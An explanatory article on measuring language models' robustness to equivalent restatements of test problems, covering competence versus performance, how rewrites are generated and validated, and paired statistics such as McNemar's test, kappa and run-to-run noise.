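# Do language models stay competent when a problem is restated? Robustness to changes in problem representation

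## Problems, their representations and what a test score measures

Robustness to changes in problem representation is how well a language model still solves a problem when the problem is presented in a different form. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, about homework, contracts, symptoms and much else. The same question can take many forms. For example, two patients may describe the same complaint in different words, and a textbook and a spreadsheet may set out the same calculation differently. Researchers mostly study this robustness by rewriting the items of an existing test and comparing a model's answers to the original and rewritten versions.

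Take a bakery's sales over three days, first as a story, then as equations, then as a list of premises in a new order:

- On Monday a bakery sold 4 trays of rolls. On Tuesday it sold twice as many trays as on Monday, and on Wednesday 3 more than on Tuesday. How many trays did it sell on Wednesday?
- *m* = 4, *t* = 2*m*, *w* = *t* + 3. Find *w*.
- (a) On Wednesday the bakery sold 3 more trays than on Tuesday. (b) On Monday it sold 4 trays. (c) On Tuesday it sold twice as many trays as on Monday. How many trays did it sell on Wednesday?

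The answer is 11 in all three forms (4, then 8, then 11). Each form has the same three quantities, linked by the same two relations, and the solver has to find the same one. The equations leave out the bakery, so the solver no longer has to turn sentences into arithmetic. The list keeps nearly all the story's words but changes their order, so a reader who calculates line by line gets stuck on the first line, which depends on a figure for Tuesday that appears only in the last. Someone who can do the sum should still reach 11 from any of the three, though people too find some restated puzzles harder than the originals.

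### What a model receives and how a benchmark scores it

A language model receives each of these forms as a sequence of tokens. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a short word, a piece of a longer word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses that sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

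The model receives the three bakery problems as three different sequences, with no label marking them as the same problem. If it treats them alike, it learned to do so in training. The sequence usually also includes instructions, requirements for how to write the answer, and sometimes a few worked examples. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists prompt format, tokenization (how text is split into tokens), context length and output constraints among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

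To compare models, researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and the commonest score is accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Write *N* for the number of items and let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the model's answer to item *i* matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Then

accuracy = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

so a model that gets 170 of 200 items right has an accuracy of 85%.

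The fraction is a noisy measure. A program usually has to find the answer in the model's output, and it may reject "eleven trays" where the rule requires "11". Many systems also pick tokens with some randomness, so they can get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate over mixed items and implementation choices, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. More runs and a better answer-reading program can reduce that noise, but the fraction still normally includes each problem only once, in one wording.

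### Restatement, attack and change of subject

A problem's representation is the form it is presented in, including its wording, order, names, notation and answer format. An equivalent restatement changes the representation but keeps the problem's facts, constraints, goal and correct answer. A variant is any altered version, whether or not it is equivalent. If the bakery sells 5 trays on Monday instead of 4, the answer becomes 13, so the new text is a variant but not an equivalent restatement. A model that fails on it may have trouble with the new numbers even if it handles rewording well.

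Jiang and Zhai (2026) formalize this idea in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They present an underlying problem *z* in several ways, each of which must preserve its correct answer *y*\*(*z*), so *y*\*(π(*z*)) = *y*\*(*z*) for every presentation π. Their problems concern people standing in a line. They change "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and reorder the premises, but the answer to whether Amy is in front of Dan stays the same. They also keep the logical form fixed. Preserving the answer isn't enough, because different problems can share one: "What is 7 + 4?" and the bakery problem both have the answer 11. Rewrites need careful checking, since a misplaced pronoun can change who sold what.

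Robustness to restatement means that a model stays correct across such versions. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that answers 12 to all three bakery problems gets all of them wrong.

The word "robustness" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In research on image recognition, it often concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a machine into giving a strange answer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mentions ordinary photographs that a machine relabels from "orange" to "power drill" after a slight alteration. In a deliberate attack of this sort, the attacker tries changes until one works, so the result is evidence about something close to the worst case. Ordinary restatement needs no attacker, since a nurse and a patient will word the same symptoms differently without meaning to mislead anyone.

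An attack differs from an innocent paraphrase more in how the tester chose the wording than in the wording itself. Someone who writes a hundred innocent paraphrases and keeps only the one that makes the model fail has carried out an attack, and that one failure is a poor guide to how often the model will fail for everyday users.

Changing a problem's subject matter is different from restating it. When the subject changes from bakery sums to compound interest, or from adult patients to children, the correct answers change, and so does the knowledge they require. A model can fail the new problem simply because it never had that knowledge. A restated problem requires the same knowledge as the original, or very nearly the same. A new notation can add a small requirement of its own, which is one of the harder complications in interpreting the tests.

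### Competence and performance

Suppose a model answers the bakery story correctly and the reordered list wrongly. It may have a general method for such sums and have made a mistake applying it to the list, or it may have no general method and have solved the story some other way.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky addressed a similar ambiguity in linguistics by separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. Natural speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan, but these are poor evidence that the speaker does not know the language. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who had unlimited memory and was never distracted or mistaken, so linguists have to infer the system of rules from imperfect data. On Chomsky's account, that system covers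 an infinite range of sentences, most of which no speaker will ever meet. This part of the idea applies fairly well to arithmetic and logic, since someone who knows the rule for addition knows it for sums that nobody has yet written down.

Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, where he thought researchers had neglected it. His examples show that failures that look alike can have different causes. An English speaker may lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out, but cannot follow Mandarin because they never learned it. Researchers can tell such cases apart by removing the suspected constraint and testing again, as psychologists do with infants. A baby who drops a favourite toy may not know that unsupported things fall, or may only have poor control of its hands, so researchers devised tests that require no grasping.

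*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence without using the word "know", which avoids the objection that a machine does not "know" anything and that the distinction therefore assumes a human mind. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A giant lookup table of memorised sums would lack competence at addition, because it could not answer a sum outside the table. A general procedure would be competent, even if it worked quite differently from the human method.

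A slightly more demanding definition of competence is useful for tests of restatement. Here, competence is the capacity to apply a piece of knowledge or a rule reliably across the problems it governs, and performance is what a model does on particular test items under particular conditions. Neither definition depends on whether a model resembles a human speaker. Linguists separately dispute whether language models can serve as scientific models of human competence or only of human performance, a question that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes up.

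Researchers agree less on where to look for a language model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes looking at the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text, and treats its answers to prompts as performance. This suits grammar, where a tester can compare the probability of a correct sentence with that of an incorrect one, but it requires direct access to the probabilities, and for a problem with several steps it is less clear which strings to compare. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) starts from the properties on which performance depends. If speakers use certain properties of language to do a task, their performance should vary with those properties and stay constant when others change. In the bakery problem, the answer should change with Monday's figure but not with the order of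 the sentences. Restatement tests check the second of these conditions.

### Why one form of each problem is not enough

Imagine two models that both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 word problems. The first has a general procedure for solving them, but loses 20 items because it writes the right number in a format that the scoring program rejects. The second has no procedure and reproduces the answers to 80 items whose exact text was in its training data, a problem called contamination. The score understates the first model's competence and overstates the second's. Millière and Rathkopf make the same point with two students, one who cheats and passes and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that people still often infer competence from good results and a lack of it from bad ones. According to Millière and Rathkopf,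 researchers on language models guard mainly against the mistake of inferring competence from good results.

Adding more problems does not solve this. As long as every problem appears in only one form, no calculation on the scores can separate the effect of the problem from the effect of its form. A thousand more problems would only give a more precise estimate of how well the model does on problems in their published wording.

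A large benchmark contains many styles of wording, so a high score is some evidence that a model's success does not depend on any single style. But the score does not show whether the model would have solved a given problem if it had been worded differently. The published wording is also the version most likely to have been in the training data. It is therefore uncertain whether the test measures the ability it is named after (its construct validity).

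Testing a second form of the same problem adds the missing comparison. Jiang and Zhai require a competent model to achieve *C*₀ = *C*₁ = … = *C*ₖ = 1, where *C*₀ refers to the original version and *C*₁ to *C*ₖ refer to its restatements. The model must meet this condition for every problem the rule governs, including larger instances. One reliable failure violates the condition, but no finite number of successes can establish it because the family of problems is infinite. A good result therefore supports a claim only about the range that the test covered.

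A wrong answer also does not show why the model failed. Jiang and Zhai borrow a distinction from work on human reasoning, between reasoning *to* an interpretation and reasoning *from* one. In the bakery problem, the first is getting from the sentence about Wednesday to *w* = *t* + 3, and the second is calculating with that equation. A wrong answer to the reordered list could come from a breakdown at either stage. It could also come from what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary factor, something that masks an ability the model has, such as a side demand to count or too little room for intermediate steps.

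Jiang and Zhai treat handling equivalent formulations as part of the competence itself, so a model that cannot do so falls short by definition, whatever the reason, whereas Millière and Rathkopf would first ask whether the new form had added a separate difficulty. Which reading is better depends on the purpose. A scientist trying to explain the model needs to know why it failed, but a hospital using it has less reason to care, since its staff will phrase questions as they please and will get the same wrong answer whether the ability is masked or missing.

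Three questions need different kinds of evidence. The first is how much performance changes when a problem's form changes but its content stays the same. This can be measured, and the answer may differ by model, subject and kind of rewriting. The second is whether a change in performance means that the model lacks the competence, had memorised the test, or met an obstacle on the way to the answer. The third is whether tests of this kind can support a claim made to a regulator, who has to decide whether a particular system is robust enough for a particular use.

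## How equivalent versions of a problem are made and checked

Measuring how much performance depends on a problem's form requires two versions that differ only in form. The method for making them comes from software testing, where testers often cannot tell whether a program's output is right because they have no independent way to get the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new tests from old ones that the program had apparently passed. For example, sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* for every *x*, so a program that computes sines should give the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234. If the two outputs differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct sine. This kind of testing does require someone who knows the subject well enough to say which outputs must match.

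*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar approach to language software with a tool called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the tool's three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one ability. An invariance test changes the input without changing what the answer should be, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should alter the answer predictably. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Restating a benchmark item is an invariance test. Because the benchmark has an answer key, researchers can check whether the two answers are correct as well as whether they match.

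### Kinds of equivalent change

Equivalent changes range from reordering the answer options to replacing sentences with symbols.

| Change | Original | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order and format | (A) 11 trays, (B) 8 trays | (A) 8 trays, (B) 11 trays |
| Synonyms and syntax | How many trays did the bakery sell on Wednesday? | Wednesday's sales came to how many trays? |
| Names | Amy is in front of Bob. | Tovik is in front of Jelra. |
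| Premise order | Amy is in front of Bob. Bob is in front of Dan. | Bob is in front of Dan. Amy is in front of Bob. |
| Converse phrasing | Amy is in front of Bob. | Bob is behind Amy. |
| New vocabulary | Amy is in front of Bob. | Amy is older than Bob. |
| New formalism | On Tuesday it sold twice as many trays as on Monday. | *t* = 2*m* |

There is no agreed scale for how far a restated problem is from the original, and a small change can have a large effect. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the four options of medical exam questions for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 200 questions from each, fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. This surprisingly large fall needs repeating, because they tried only one model and one shuffle per question, and a mistake in matching letters to the reordered options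 could also lower the score.

The changes lower in the table can require extra knowledge. Converse phrasing works only if the solver knows that "behind" reverses "in front of". Jiang and Zhai wrote the same hidden orderings in 31 vocabularies, including left and right, born before and born after, and the invented words "vorpward" and "morpward". For the invented pair, they had to state in the prompt that one word reverses the other.

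Versions that use new vocabulary are also equivalent only in a looser sense. "Amy is older than Bob" states a different fact from "Amy is in front of Bob", though the two have the same logical structure. The shared structure is enough for a test of reasoning about order, but not for a medical question, where age itself matters. A new formalism can even make a problem easier, as the equations do for the bakery problem.

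### Changes that make a different problem

Papers on robustness often report other alterations alongside these. They can be useful tests, but they test something else.

Researchers often change the numbers, as in the bakery problem with 5 trays on Monday. A model that has memorised the answer "11" will get that version wrong. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark of school mathematics problems, varies both numbers and names. New numbers test whether a method works beyond the published figures, although accuracy may also drop because the arithmetic is harder. Adding a step, such as "on Thursday it sold 5 fewer than on Wednesday", tests how long a calculation the model can manage.

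Removing an input tests whether the model notices what is missing. Without Monday's figure, the bakery problem has no answer, and the model should say so. Medical questions are less clear-cut, because one option usually still looks best. When Xu and colleagues deleted one sentence from such questions, nine open models changed their answers in 33% to 72% of cases, depending on the model. Some of those changes may have been sensible, since the missing sentence could have contained the deciding symptom.

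In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can also replace the correct option with "none of the other answers", so that the model has to reject every wrong option instead of recognising the right one. Altering a familiar puzzle so that its answer changes tests whether the model reads the text or repeats a stock reply. For example, the original puzzle asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks weighs more, and the altered version compares two pounds of feathers with a pound of bricks. A model fails this test if it gives the same answer to both versions, whereas an invariance test requires the same answer.

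A score that combines these kinds of change is hard to interpret because it can hide differences between them. Jiang and Zhai note that GSM-Plus, another mathematics benchmark, includes both changes that preserve the answer and changes that alter it, so its overall score doesn't measure robustness to restatement. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on lung cancer questions with irrelevant details added and, separately, with false premises added. On the 17 questions that called for a treatment or management decision, the irrelevant details lowered its score only from 0.62 to 0.60, while the false premises lowered it to 0.33.

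### Three ways to produce variants

A template is a problem with some words or numbers replaced by blanks, plus rules for filling them. A bakery template might begin "On Monday a bakery sold *m* trays", with 2*m* + 3 as the answer. One template yields thousands of variants, and changing only the names gives equivalent ones. Mistakes come from combinations that nobody checked. For example, if the template said "half as many", an odd *m* would give a fractional number of trays.

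Search-and-replace rules are riskier because they edit text that someone else wrote. Xu and colleagues applied such rules to medical questions. One rule swaps "man" and "woman", even if the next sentence mentions the patient's prostate. Another changes "two weeks" to "two years", which they classed as leaving the clinical content intact, although they concede that a change of time scale sometimes matters to the decision. The time rules applied to only about 1% of questions. The rules for severity and negation applied to 14% and 10%, so results from them describe a fairly narrow selection of the benchmark.

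A program can generate a problem from its answer. Jiang and Zhai's program picks names from a pool of about 2,500, puts them in a hidden order, writes a sentence about each neighbouring pair and shuffles the sentences. The question is about the two people at the ends, and the program computes the answer from the hidden order. For a second task, it writes each logical rule with the conditions before or after the conclusion, like "if it rains, the match is off" or "the match is off whenever it rains". An exact solver then works out whether a given conclusion follows from the rules. Generating problems this way gives a reliable answer key, but only for problems that a programmer can specify completely.

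Generators can still produce a lopsided set of problems. In one version of Jiang and Zhai's program, every problem was valid, but the rewritten sentences always concerned the people at the back of the line. When Jiang and Zhai spread the same number of rewrites along the whole line, accuracy on the restated problems was lower in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. The lopsided set had therefore made most of the models look more robust than they were. The largest drop was for GPT-5, a 2025 model run with minimal reasoning, from 90.5% to 82.8% on problems worded with "before" and "after". The questions also allow a shortcut. They always concern the two people at the ends of the line, so a model can answer from one sentence about either person without following the whole chain.

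The third method is to have a language model rewrite the problem. A model can handle almost any problem, including ones that no programmer could specify, but it may drop a condition, add a detail or make a fact less precise. Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase clinical questions under rules that forbid changing any number or condition. They give "kidneys not great" as an acceptable substitute for reduced eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter. That phrase could mean anything from a mild decline to near failure, and the right dose of a drug may depend on which it is. Unless the actual figure appears elsewhere in the question, the rewrite has removed a fact. Automatic checks reject rewrites that break the rules. Clinicians checked the benchmark's automated scoring and agreed with it 90% of the time, but Chen and colleagues do not report a similar human check of the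 rewrites.

### A validity check, step by step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, describe a fuller check. They wanted to know whether a better statement of a problem helps models solve it (it often did), and had a language model rewrite problems in mathematics, logic and code. The rewriting model saw each problem but not its answer. They call a rewrite legal if it meets four conditions, which the bakery problem can illustrate:

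- It keeps the entities, quantities, units, relations and assumptions. Changing "twice as many trays" to "two more trays" breaks this condition.
- It keeps the constraints and the goal. Asking for the total over three days breaks it.
- It keeps the set of correct answers and the required type, precision and format. Asking for the answer to the nearest ten breaks it.
- It does not give away any of the solution. Adding "so it sold 8 on Tuesday" breaks it.

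A permitted rewrite may suggest a different route to the answer. For example, adding "First find Tuesday's sales" would be allowed because it adds no facts and solves no part of the problem. But it gives the solver part of a plan, so any improvement may come from the hint rather than from clearer wording.

A program first checks each rewrite for missing numbers, changed units and inserted answers. GPT-4o then compares the rewrite with the original and flags changes of meaning, dropped or added constraints, and leaked answers. Rewrites that fail are redone, up to a fixed number of attempts. Finally, people check samples. Two annotators independently judged whether each of 240 rewrites from the validated set was legal, and they agreed on 95.0% of them.

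Some of that agreement would happen by luck. If nearly every rewrite is legal, two annotators who almost always answer "legal" will usually agree, even if they never read the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 overall. It was 1.00 for rewrites that split a problem into subgoals and 0.82 for those that recast it as another kind of task. For rewrites that strip away surface detail it was only 0.34, although the annotators agreed on 91.2% of them, because "illegal" labels were rare in that group.

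Two annotators can agree that a rewrite is bad, so high agreement does not show that the rewrites were good. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many rewrites the annotators rejected, but a rough estimate is possible. An agreement of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.72 imply a chance agreement of about 0.82. If both annotators used the label "illegal" equally often, each used it for about 10% of the rewrites. The same calculation gives about 22% for the rewrites that recast the task. These estimates are approximate because of rounding, but they suggest that a fair number of faulty rewrites passed the checks by both the program and GPT-4o.

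Two examples from Zhang and colleagues show how hard it is to distinguish restating a problem from changing it. In the first, the original question is how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work. The rewrite makes it a policy-style evaluation "with extra scenario detail", and GPT-4o-mini, which had answered the original correctly, gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues present this as a valid rewrite that lowers performance, but the added detail arguably breaks their own conditions. The second is a coding task that calls for a function to add a tuple to a list. GPT-4o-mini changes the existing list and fails the test, which requires a new one. The rewritten question is what the list should look like afterwards, and the model passes, perhaps because the rewrite clarified the request.

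### What two clinicians made of 197 medical edits

Xu and colleagues edited medical questions to test whether a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, actually drives its answer. They tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks. Eleven were small open models, two of them trained for reasoning, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. None is newer than 2025. Some of the 30 editing rules damaged the written reasoning, and others changed the question. Most of the question edits were meant to change the clinical evidence, for example by negating a symptom or shifting the patient's age. When "acute" was changed to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

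When age, sex, severity or negation was edited, the open models neither mentioned the change nor altered their answer in 72.9% of cases. Damaging the written reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged in most models. At the median, nine of the open models did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning mostly does not drive the answer. The 72.9% figure alone would not establish this, because a model could consider the new detail without mentioning it and correctly keep its answer. The other two results do not have that weakness. Xu and colleagues had less evidence for the three commercial models because they had not stored the edited reasoning.

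Two board-certified clinicians checked whether the correct answer had changed in 197 of the edited questions, without knowing which model had answered them. One clinician saw a clear change in 1.5% of the questions, and the other saw none. Both considered the answer definitely unchanged in only 60.4% of the questions, because the stricter clinician called 38.1% ambiguous, while the more lenient one called 10.2% ambiguous.

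They disagreed even more about whether the edited questions were valid:

| Judgement of the edited question | Lenient clinician | Strict clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| Borderline | 39.6% | 36.5% |
| Invalid | 5.6% | 26.9% |

Kappa was 0.18, not far above chance agreement. An invalid question can still have the same correct option. For example, if an edit says that a patient "does not present with" chest pain and the next sentence describes the chest pain, the question contradicts itself, but the same option may still be the best of the four. A valid question is also not necessarily equivalent to the original, since most of the edits were supposed to change the evidence.

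The 0.18 cannot fairly be compared directly with the 0.72 of Zhang and colleagues, because their annotators chose between two labels rather than three and mostly judged problems with definite answers. A comparison within the medical study is more informative, since two clinicians agreed perfectly on which rules were meant to change clinical evidence (κ = 1.00), but clinicians disagreed about what the rules had done to particular questions.

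The clinicians also judged 75 cases in which a model changed its answer after an edit. The lenient clinician considered 17.3% of the changes harmful and the strict one 33.3%. They agreed that 13.3% were harmful. In one of these, a model moved a patient with signs of sepsis to a non-urgent option after an edit to the patient's demographic details.

### How disputed rewrites affect a reported drop

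Suppose a model gets 80% of the original problems right and 70% of the rewrites. If a rewrite has changed the correct answer, the scoring program will still use the old key and count a correct response as wrong. If 10% of the rewrites had this fault, they could account for up to 8 percentage points of the 10-point drop (10% of 80), leaving as little as 2 points due to the change in form.

Two raters can give very different estimates of how much of the drop faulty rewrites could explain. If they rejected 5.6% and 26.9% of the rewrites, as the clinicians did, and every rejected rewrite had a changed answer, faulty rewrites could explain up to 4.5 points of the drop by the first rater's count and all of it by the second's. The medical edits are probably not that bad, because the clinicians found almost no clear shifts. Ambiguity causes a milder version of this problem, because it makes a second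 answer defensible and a model that switches to that answer counts as having failed.

Faulty rewrites can also hide a drop in performance by leaking part of the solution or clarifying a confusing request. The risk grows when researchers credit a model with its best result over several rewrites, as Zhang and colleagues do for their largest gain. With five rewrites per problem and a 10% fault rate, about 41% of problems would have at least one faulty version if the faults were independent (1 − 0.9⁵). Many of those faults would not make the problem easier, so the 41% does not estimate how much of the gain is spurious.

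Researchers can reduce this problem by also reporting the drop for only the rewrites that every rater accepted. Applied strictly to the medical sample, this rule would keep the 119 questions on which both clinicians saw no shift. The result would be easier to interpret, but it would rest on fewer questions and probably on simpler edits, since raters tend to agree on those.

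## How robustness to restatement is measured

Once a set of rewrites has passed its checks, the simplest way to score a model is to subtract its accuracy on the rewrites from its accuracy on the originals. This drop can be close to zero even if the model's answers change often, because the problems it solves only in rewritten form can offset those it solves only in original form.

Take an invented test of 100 problems, each in two forms:

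| | Restatement right | Restatement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 55 | 15 |
| **Original wrong** | 13 | 17 |

The model solves 70% of the 100 original problems and 68% of the restatements, so its accuracy drops by only 2 points. Yet it solves 28 of the problems in only one form, 15 in the original and 13 in the restatement. It solves the other 55 in both forms, and these are the only problems on which a user who needs the right answer whatever the wording can rely on it.

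### Both right, both wrong, or one of each

Jiang and Zhai sort such pairs into three groups. *R*, the robust correctness, is the share of problems that the model gets right in both forms. *D* is the share it gets wrong in both. *U*, the presentation-dependent share, is the share it gets right in exactly one. Then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2

invariance = *R* + *D*

The second line holds because each problem in *U* contributes one right answer out of two. In the invented test, *R* is 55%, *D* is 17% and *U* is 28%, so the mean accuracy is 69% and the invariance is 72%.

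The two accuracies alone don't determine *R*. If they are *A*₀ and *A*₁, *R* can be anything from *A*₀ + *A*₁ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of the two. With accuracies of 70% and 68%, *R* could be as low as 38%, meaning the model solves 62% of the problems in only one of the two forms, or as high as 68%, which reduces that share to 2%. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the answers problem by problem.

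Some papers report a flip rate, the share of problems on which the model's answer changes. For yes-or-no questions, the flip rate equals *U*, but it does not show how the remaining problems divide into *R* and *D*. For questions with more possible answers, it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, so it can be larger than *U*.

Researchers need a rule for scoring unreadable answers. Jiang and Zhai allowed Gemma-4-31B, an open model, only 20 tokens per answer, and it often began to reason instead of answering yes or no. Its invariance was 91.6% when they excluded pairs with an unreadable answer and 72.9% when they counted those pairs as disagreements.

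### Testing whether one form is harder

A researcher who sees a 2-point drop will want to know whether it could be luck. The usual test for paired results is one that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It ignores the problems with the same outcome in both forms, here the 55 and the 17, and looks only at how the others divide. If neither form is harder, each of these problems is as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. With *b* problems right only in the original form and *c* right only in the restatement, the test statistic is

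χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

For 15 and 13 this is 1/28, or about 0.04, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.85. In other words, if neither form were harder, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 13 would turn up about 85% of the time. (The −1 corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers. When *b* + *c* is below about 25, researchers normally calculate the coin-toss probability directly.)

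The test can give different results for the same pair of accuracies. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares two models that get 99.7% and 99.6% of 10,000 items right. If the first model gets 11 items right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 1 right that the first gets wrong, the *p*-value is about 0.006. If those counts are 25 and 15, it is about 0.15, because a 10-item gap is much more likely to arise by chance among 40 items than among 12.

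So the invented test gives no good evidence that either form is harder overall, but the form could still affect which problems the model solves. If the model had solved 50 problems only in the original form and the other 50 only in the restatement, the *p*-value would be even higher, although success on every problem would depend on the form. GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, showed a similar pattern on Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems. It got 278 problems right in only one form and 314 in only the other. That difference is not significant, but the model's *U* was 32.9%.

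The result does not show that the two accuracies are equal either. With 28 form-dependent problems, the *p*-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 20 to 8, a drop of 12 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes this inability to detect smaller differences as a common weakness of natural language processing research. The chance that McNemar's test detects a real difference depends on the size of the difference, the number of items and how often the two sets of results agree, and a small test will detect only a large effect.

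### Agreement by chance

Suppose the 100 problems are yes-or-no questions. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would agree with itself on half of them, so an invariance of 72% is less impressive than it looks. It is less impressive still if the model favours one answer. If a model says yes with probability *q* whatever the question, two of its answers match with probability

*e* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

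which is 50% for *q* = 0.5 and 68% for *q* = 0.8. Jiang and Zhai take *q* from the model's actual answers to both forms and then make the same correction that Cohen's kappa makes for human raters:

κ = (invariance − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

An invariance of 72% gives a κ of 0.44 if half of the model's answers are yes, but only about 0.13 if 80% are. If all of its answers are yes, invariance is 100% and κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

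κ corrects for chance agreement, but it still does not measure correctness. A model that always gave the opposite of the right answer would get every question wrong in both forms, yet its κ would be a perfect 1 if half its answers were yes. Raw invariance has the same limitation. An invariance of 72% is compatible with any mean accuracy from 14% (if *R* is zero) to 86% (if *D* is zero), so the figure is of little use unless the paper also reports *R* or the accuracy.

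When the answer is a number, as with the bakery's trays, two wrong answers rarely match by chance, but a model can still get both forms right by chance. If success on one form were unrelated to success on the other, the invented model would get about 48% of the problems right in both (0.70 × 0.68). The actual 55% is only 7 points higher, even though some problems are presumably easier than others in any form.

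### Noise between runs

Some of the 28% may have nothing to do with the form, since a model's answer can change between runs of the same prompt. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, two independent runs give one right and one wrong answer with probability

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, 18% if *p* is 0.9, and 50% if *p* is 0.5.

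Models with the same accuracy can have different amounts of this noise. A model with 70% accuracy might always solve the same 70% of problems and fail the rest, in which case two runs never disagree. Or it might have a 70% chance of solving each problem, in which case two runs disagree on about 42% of them. The second model would have a *U* of about 42% on any set of restatements, even if the wording had no effect on it.

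Testers need to run the original prompt at least twice, so they can compare how often a model's answer changes when the prompt is repeated with how often it changes when the problem is restated. Jiang and Zhai did this for their ordering problems. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer to an identical prompt 96.4% of the time and the same answer to the original and the restatement 87.9% of the time. The gap of about 8.5 points is better evidence of sensitivity to form than the 12.1% disagreement between the original and the restatement.

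Running both versions more than once is better still, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Suppose a model solves the original with probability *p* and the restatement with probability *r*. If it answers each version once, the chance that exactly one answer is right is *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*). If it answers the same version twice, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the original and 2*r*(1 − *r*) for the restatement. The first chance exceeds the average of the other two by (*p* − *r*)².

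For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.6, the two forms disagree 42% of the time. Repeats of the original disagree 18% of the time and repeats of the restatement 48%, for an average of 33%. The 9-point difference between 42% and 33% equals (*p* − *r*)², or 0.3². A tester who repeated only the original would put the effect at 24 points (42 − 18). If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the original was the harder form, the same tester would compare 42% with 48% and find no effect.

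Noise in a model's answers can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording, but it can also hide real sensitivity. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests language models used as judges, and measures how much rewording a prompt lowers a judge's agreement with itself, compared with repeating the prompt exactly. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but the measured effect tended to be smaller for judges that were less consistent on identical prompts. One judge disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts, and that much noise makes a real effect of wording hard to detect.

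Averaging over several runs makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two kinds of noise, one from variation in a model's repeated answers to the same question and the other from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons between models, the first is usually larger, and averaging reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for a conventional unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning should apply when one model is tested on two forms of the same problems. Averaging cannot remove the noise from the choice of questions, so a result on 164 problems is still limited by the small sample, however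 many times the model answers them.

Researchers also need this kind of comparison when they edit a detail to test a model for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result is not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. The researchers then reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Their baseline was paraphrases that changed a similar share of the tokens, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect bias.

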